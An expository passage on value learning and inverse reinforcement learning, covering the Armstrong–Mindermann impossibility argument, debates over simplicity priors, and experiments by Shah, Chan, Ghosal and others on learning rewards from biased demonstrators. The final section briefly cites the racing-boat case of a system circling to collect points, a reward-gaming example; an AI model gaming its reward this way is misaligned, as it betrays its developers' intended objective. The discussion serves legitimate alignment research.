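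Kokotajlo also criticised the conjecture, proposing instead that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If so, the degenerate pairs are slightly longer, because each of them contains the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy is "apply this planner to this reward function". This hypothesis is compatible with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved, and their qualitative arguments are only weak evidence against it. The intended pair may be very complex, but so is the behaviour it has to generate. The fact that nobody has found the pair yet is also weak evidence, since people haven't finished finding the laws of physics either.

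Armstrong answered that the intended pair, unlike the policy, contains a measure of how far the person falls short in every situation. This measure is trivial in the degenerate pairs, because the indifferent and greedy planners make no mistakes and the anti-greedy planner makes the same mistake at every step. He compared the pairs to two compressed files. If one unpacks into a picture and the other into the same picture plus another detailed one, the second file should be larger unless the extra picture is easy to work out from the first.

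Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, then the shortest description of the policy already contains the information about biases. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get the biases from the policy, but said that nobody's having found one was evidence against it.

Armstrong also pointed out that even without the argument from biases, simplicity can't separate the intended pair from its negative. Kokotajlo thought this would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, since two parts of any theory can be reversed so that the changes cancel. The original and altered theories would also be only similar in complexity, not equal, and a search for the simplest theory would find the original first.

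I think Kokotajlo is right about the conjecture. The arguments for it make it plausible, but they don't show that the intended pair is longer than the alternatives. His criticism doesn't undermine the proofs about the degenerate and negative pairs, and those proofs limit how much his own hypothesis could help. Even if the intended pair were the shortest, it would be at most c bits shorter than each degenerate pair, and no amount of data could widen the gap.

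A small lead could still be useful. Suppose the friend's account is eight times as probable as its negative, and those are the only two possibilities. Then tea has an expected value of 8/9 − 1/9, or 7/9, and coffee has a value of zero, so the helper serves tea. But if the negative is ahead by a single bit, the helper serves coffee, and the proofs don't establish which is ahead.

Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient. He expected better theories of the brain to explain behaviour through many interacting parts that wouldn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue, perhaps philosophically, about which parts an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on.

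Armstrong thought that we sometimes infer motives by something like simplicity. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but makes only small, conspicuous donations to ineffective charities. It is simpler to suppose that he wants to look as if he cares than to suppose that he does care and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, and many people would draw the simpler conclusion. This shows that simplicity can help once we have agreed on what sort of thing a motive is.

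### Looking inside the brain

A commenter argued to Armstrong that a complete model of someone's brain would solve the problem. People know their own preferences, the commenter reasoned, so the information must be somewhere in the brain, and a perfect simulation would contain it too.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent does help. A woman is playing poker against a man she may be attracted to. She holds a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. The cards make that unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

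Suppose we can read the program that she runs. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates her chance from the man's behaviour and calls if that chance is below one half. We can tell which woman wants the money, but only because the program's variables have names, such as one for her chance of winning. Brain activity has no such names, so someone has to establish that a certain pattern is an estimate of her chance of winning and not, for example, a hope of winning.

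In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argues that because people can interpret one another, some part of the brain must do the interpreting, and an AI could try to find that part and copy it. If it is fairly separate from the rest of the brain, a few labelled examples might be enough to locate it. If it is not, the AI would already need a human theory of mind to find the one in the brain. Armstrong still thinks that access to the brain makes the task easier. We could label one region as involved in pleasure and another as retrieving memories, and we would probably need fewer labels than if we had only behaviour.

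Armstrong told the commenter who proposed simulating the brain that preferences are an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise Dennett's view as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only about how well that description fits. Armstrong agrees with much of this, but he wants an interpretation of the woman that tells him which drink to give her. Dennett's stance succeeds if it predicts well, and that test can't settle the choice of drink because the tea lover and the tea hater are equally good interpretations of her by that standard.

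Knowing what people want does help us predict them. Armstrong's explanation is that we do this largely by imagining ourselves in their place, using mental machinery that already has ideas about wants and mistakes built in. This machinery makes some explanations feel simpler than they are. "Thor is angry" is an easy explanation of lightning for a human, but it would take far longer to write as a program than the laws of electromagnetism.

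A commenter was not convinced, and gave the example of a hockey match. The teams change ends after the first period, so a description of where each player skates would need rewriting. "Each team wants the puck in the other team's goal" covers both periods, so even an AI with no human empathy should find it useful to separate what the players want from how they play. This is a good reason to think that wants are more than a human habit of thought. It doesn't settle which goal a team wants to score in, because a team that wanted to score in its own goal, but was so bad at pursuing this that it did the opposite, would also change direction after the first period. Armstrong accepted that an AI might separate people's wants from their behaviour as we do, and said the question was worth investigating empirically.

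## Experiments with learners that are given extra assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested part of this question in 2019. They accepted that a learner with no assumptions about the planner can't recover a reward function, and looked for modest assumptions that would let it succeed. In their simulations, a learner that began by treating the demonstrator as competent earned about 85 percent of the available reward. Without that initial assumption, it earned about as much as it would have by guessing.

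### Learning the planner and the reward together

The demonstrators were programs that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties, walls blocked some of the others, and a program could slip sideways on any move. The researchers had written the reward functions themselves, so they could check the learner's answers.

One demonstrator planned optimally and five had biases. Two of the biased ones were hyperbolic discounters. The naive discounter set out for a large reward but stopped at a small one on the way, while the sophisticated discounter anticipated the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around the small reward. A short-sighted demonstrator ignored distant rewards. An overconfident one walked close to penalties because it underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one made needless detours. Each of the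 six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

The learner used a neural network as its planner. The network took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. Training could adjust the network, the guessed rewards or both until the policy matched the demonstrations. Every version of the learner assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar grids. Shah and colleagues then tried two further assumptions.

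In one version, the learner was given the reward functions behind 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the other version, the learner was given no rewards. The researchers first trained its planner to imitate an optimal agent, then let it depart from optimality to fit the demonstrations. For comparison, they also trained planners on the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal or noisily rational.

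The researchers scored each learner by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measuring the true reward the plan earned, as a share of the maximum. The averages below cover all twelve demonstrators and ten runs with different random seeds.

| What the learner had to go on | Share of attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
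| Knows the rewards for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Planner starts near-optimal, then trains together with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Planner starts near-optimal, then trains in turns with the rewards | 85.0% |
| No such start, planner and rewards train together | 2.6% |
| No such start, planner and rewards train in turns | −3.9% |

The paper's text and table disagree about which figures are for training together and which are for training in turns. For an optimal demonstrator, the text gives 86.2 percent for training together, but the table lists 86.2 percent for training in turns and 88.5 percent for training together. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is too small to matter here.

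The two results near zero illustrate the impossibility theorem. Shah explained them in a podcast interview with Filan (2020). Without further assumptions, the learner finds some planner and some reward function that together produce the right behaviour, but the reward function is arbitrary. Rewards and penalties were about equally common in the grids, so an agent that pursues an arbitrary reward function scores about zero on average. If the learner had consistently found the negative of the true reward function, it would have scored far below zero.

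Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learner predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had been rearranged. The learner that scored 2.6 percent was the best predictor for all twelve demonstrators. It got 69 percent of moves right on average, against 60 percent for the learner that knew most of the rewards. This result fits Christiano's earlier warning that a more accurate model of a person need not be a better guide to what the person wants, since the most accurate model here was nearly the worst guide.

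Shah told Filan that he could not formally define planning "in the same way" in different grids, because a planner could contain a separate rule for every grid and still count as one planner. He relied on neural networks' tendency to settle on simple rules. But the learners that scored near zero used the same kind of network, so that tendency was not enough by itself. The learner also needed either some known rewards or a planner that started close to optimal.

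The scores of 85 percent and above need careful interpretation, because an agent in one of these grids can do very well by going to the best square and staying there. A learner that has found that square may therefore score highly while being wrong about the other six. Those errors could matter more in a more complex task.

### Why an exact planner sometimes did better

When the demonstrator was optimal, the learned planners did worse than an exact one. Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, and the inferred rewards earned 98.1 percent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 percent for the learner with known rewards.

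Most of this gap comes from the network, not from having to learn the biases. A network trained only on optimal agents earned 87.3 percent from the same demonstrator, even though it was right to assume that the demonstrator was optimal. The network carried out ten rounds of a calculation that passes values from each square to its neighbours, and Shah thought this was too few to represent optimal planning exactly. When the planner is slightly wrong, the learner distorts the rewards so that the planner produces the demonstrator's moves.

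Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner earned only 8.7 percent from the noisily rational demonstrator and averaged 71.9 percent over all twelve demonstrators, well below the learned planners. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have outperformed all the learned planners, but the paper doesn't report one.

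Known rewards gave the best average, but the learner needed seven of them for each one it had to infer. They are also hard to obtain for real people. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, a method from experimental economics. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, so the experimenter knows the reward function up to its units. The experimenter must still assume that the person would rather have a ticket than nothing.

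### Wrong and right models of a bias

A learner with the wrong model of someone's bias can do worse than a learner that ignores the evidence. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, each by changing one part of the equation that a rational planner solves. Their optimist, for example, exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, and their short-sighted agent gives too little weight to the future. They tested these agents in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions.

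The learner watched up to 30 steps and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower was better. A learner that gave all 64 possible reward functions equal probability would score ln 64, or about 4.2. One that became confident in a wrong answer and gave the true one a probability of one in a thousand would score 6.9. Learners that treated a biased demonstrator as noisily rational could become confident in a wrong answer and score worse than if they had watched nothing.

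Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a short-sighted demonstrator that walks to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further off. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, or more.

The model of the bias did not have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that confused two models of short-sightedness. This favours the view that values can be identified from behaviour, at least for biases that somebody has already thought of.

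Chan and colleagues were more surprised to find that, when the learner had the right model, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength, revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. For example, a perfectly rational woman who prefers tea to coffee always drinks tea, however strong her preference is. A noisily rational woman sometimes drinks coffee, but less often the more she prefers tea, so the learner can infer the strength of her preference from how often she drinks coffee.

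The effect also appeared in a driving simulation where a car had to merge between two others. The driver had one of four reward functions, so identifying the right one would take ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, and the learner gained only 0.004 nats. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner gained 0.696 nats from them, about as much as from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

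In both simulations, the researchers told the learner exactly how the demonstrator planned. The results show that irrational behaviour can contain plenty of information about what the demonstrator wants, but an observer who doesn't know how the demonstrator plans can't recover that information.

### Measuring how rational someone is

If researchers know what a person is trying to do, they can measure how well the person does it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied a model of noisy rationality in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is an adjustable rationality level. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person's choices approach perfect rationality. Earlier work usually fixed β at 1 or another value.

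Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that fitted best. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1, and about the same regret as the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose someone makes a choice that is worse than the best option by an amount Δ. Then

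P(choice | true reward function) ≤ exp(−βΔ).

If Δ is 2, a learner that sets β to 1 gives the choice a probability of at most 0.14 under the true reward function. A learner that sets β to 5 gives it at most 0.00005, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. A learner that sets β too low is more cautious than necessary, but it still treats the true reward function as possible. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

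Fitting β also improved inference for people with some systematic biases that the noisy model doesn't describe, such as short-sighted people and those who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. In many cases, though, a learner with the correct model of the bias did far better. Fitting β did not help with optimists, because their best-fitting β varied a good deal from one reward function to another. A β measured on known goals was therefore a poor guide to unknown ones.

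A close fit did not guarantee success, either. For one extremely short-sighted demonstrator, the noisy model with a fitted β reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, but the learner still did worse than with the correct model. Nearly every reward function fitted about equally well, and the learner had no way to choose among them.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, aged 21 to 58. For each of five assigned reward functions, each person gave five demonstrations and answered five comparison questions. The demonstrations were difficult because the controls slipped. Fitting β on four of the reward functions made it easier to infer the fifth from demonstrations. It mattered less for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose between requesting a demonstration and a comparison, because it could request comparisons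 from people whose fitted β indicated that they demonstrated poorly.

### Guarantees in recent work

Much of the theory published in 2026 assumes the planner is known and examines what an observer can then recover. Rawat and Rust describe how two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward function of a noisily rational agent, but an observer still has to choose which environments to use.

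*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments for its demonstrations. After each demonstration, the learner works out which parts of the reward function are still uncertain and requests the next one in the environment that should reveal most about them. In tests on 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its mazes from the beginning did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in rotation did after 100.

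It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no empty square is worth more than another, which helps predict behaviour elsewhere.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after an initial tour of the environments, the worst loss in any of them shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, some loss may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward function that the available environments don't reveal.

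The guarantee still applies when the learner has the wrong model of the expert, for instance because it assumes the wrong noise level, but it then allows an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This extra error is small for an expert who is slightly careless, but large for the student who misses eight deadlines in ten. A better choice of mazes also cannot separate a planner-reward pair from its negative, since the two produce the same behaviour in every maze.

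Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the model of how people choose with a limit on how badly they do. For each demonstrator k, the researcher states a number ε_k, the most reward that this demonstrator could be losing compared with the best policy. The learner keeps a reward function r only if

max over d of (r·d) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k,

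where d_k records how often demonstrator k takes each action in each situation, d ranges over all the frequencies that some policy could produce, and r·d is the reward those frequencies earn. Every additional demonstrator can remove reward functions from the list but never restore one, and the true reward function stays on it as long as the stated limits are correct.

Kim and colleagues prove that the list can shrink to nearly the right reward functions even if no single demonstrator is good, as long as the demonstrators' combined abilities are broad enough. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward function, which would be zero for a perfect answer. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard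 method based on noisy rationality hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as preferences.

A small language model trained to judge solutions to arithmetic problems showed a similar pattern. The training used five demonstrators, who each knew one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The standard method averaged 32 percent over one to five demonstrators, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

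The limits ε_k are normative assumptions. Anyone who says that a student loses at most a certain amount by missing deadlines must already have a view about what the student wants. A tight enough limit rules out the negative of the true reward function, under which a fairly good demonstrator would do terribly, but no limit rules out a reward function that values everything equally, because all behaviour is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore also assume that the demonstrators do much better than some baseline, such as acting at random, and choose the reward function that makes the difference largest. The method requires a rough estimate of how large people's mistakes are, but no theory of how people make them.

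### From simulations to other minds

People face the same problem when they try to work out an AI system's objective from its behaviour. Someone who watched the racing boat crash round in circles, without knowing how the game was scored, could mistake a skilled collector of points for an incompetent racer. Developers have better evidence about their systems than aAlice has about humans. They can test one system in thousands of situations, and they can train copies on reward functions they wrote themselves and see how each copy behaves, much as Shah and colleagues' learner studied demonstrators with known rewards. But to learn a planner from those copies, the developers have to assume that each copy pursues what its training rewarded, and that the system they are worried about turns objectives into actions in the same way as the copies.

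Nearly all the experiments on learning from biased behaviour use simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers can't choose a real person's biases and have no independent record of what the person wants. They could ask, or infer it from other behaviour, but either method relies on assumptions about the person's biases. If those assumptions were wrong, the experiment could confirm the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their seven volunteers what to want, so their study doesn't test whether a learner can discover what people already want.

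The experimenters also chose the biases, drawing on research in human psychology. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the learner without known rewards was helped by the assumption that demonstrators were close to optimal, and most of them were. None of these experiments included a demonstrator as foreign to the learner as humans are to aAlice. A simulation could include one, because the experimenters would still know its reward function, and a learner that initially assumes the demonstrator is competent might then go wrong in the way aAlice does.
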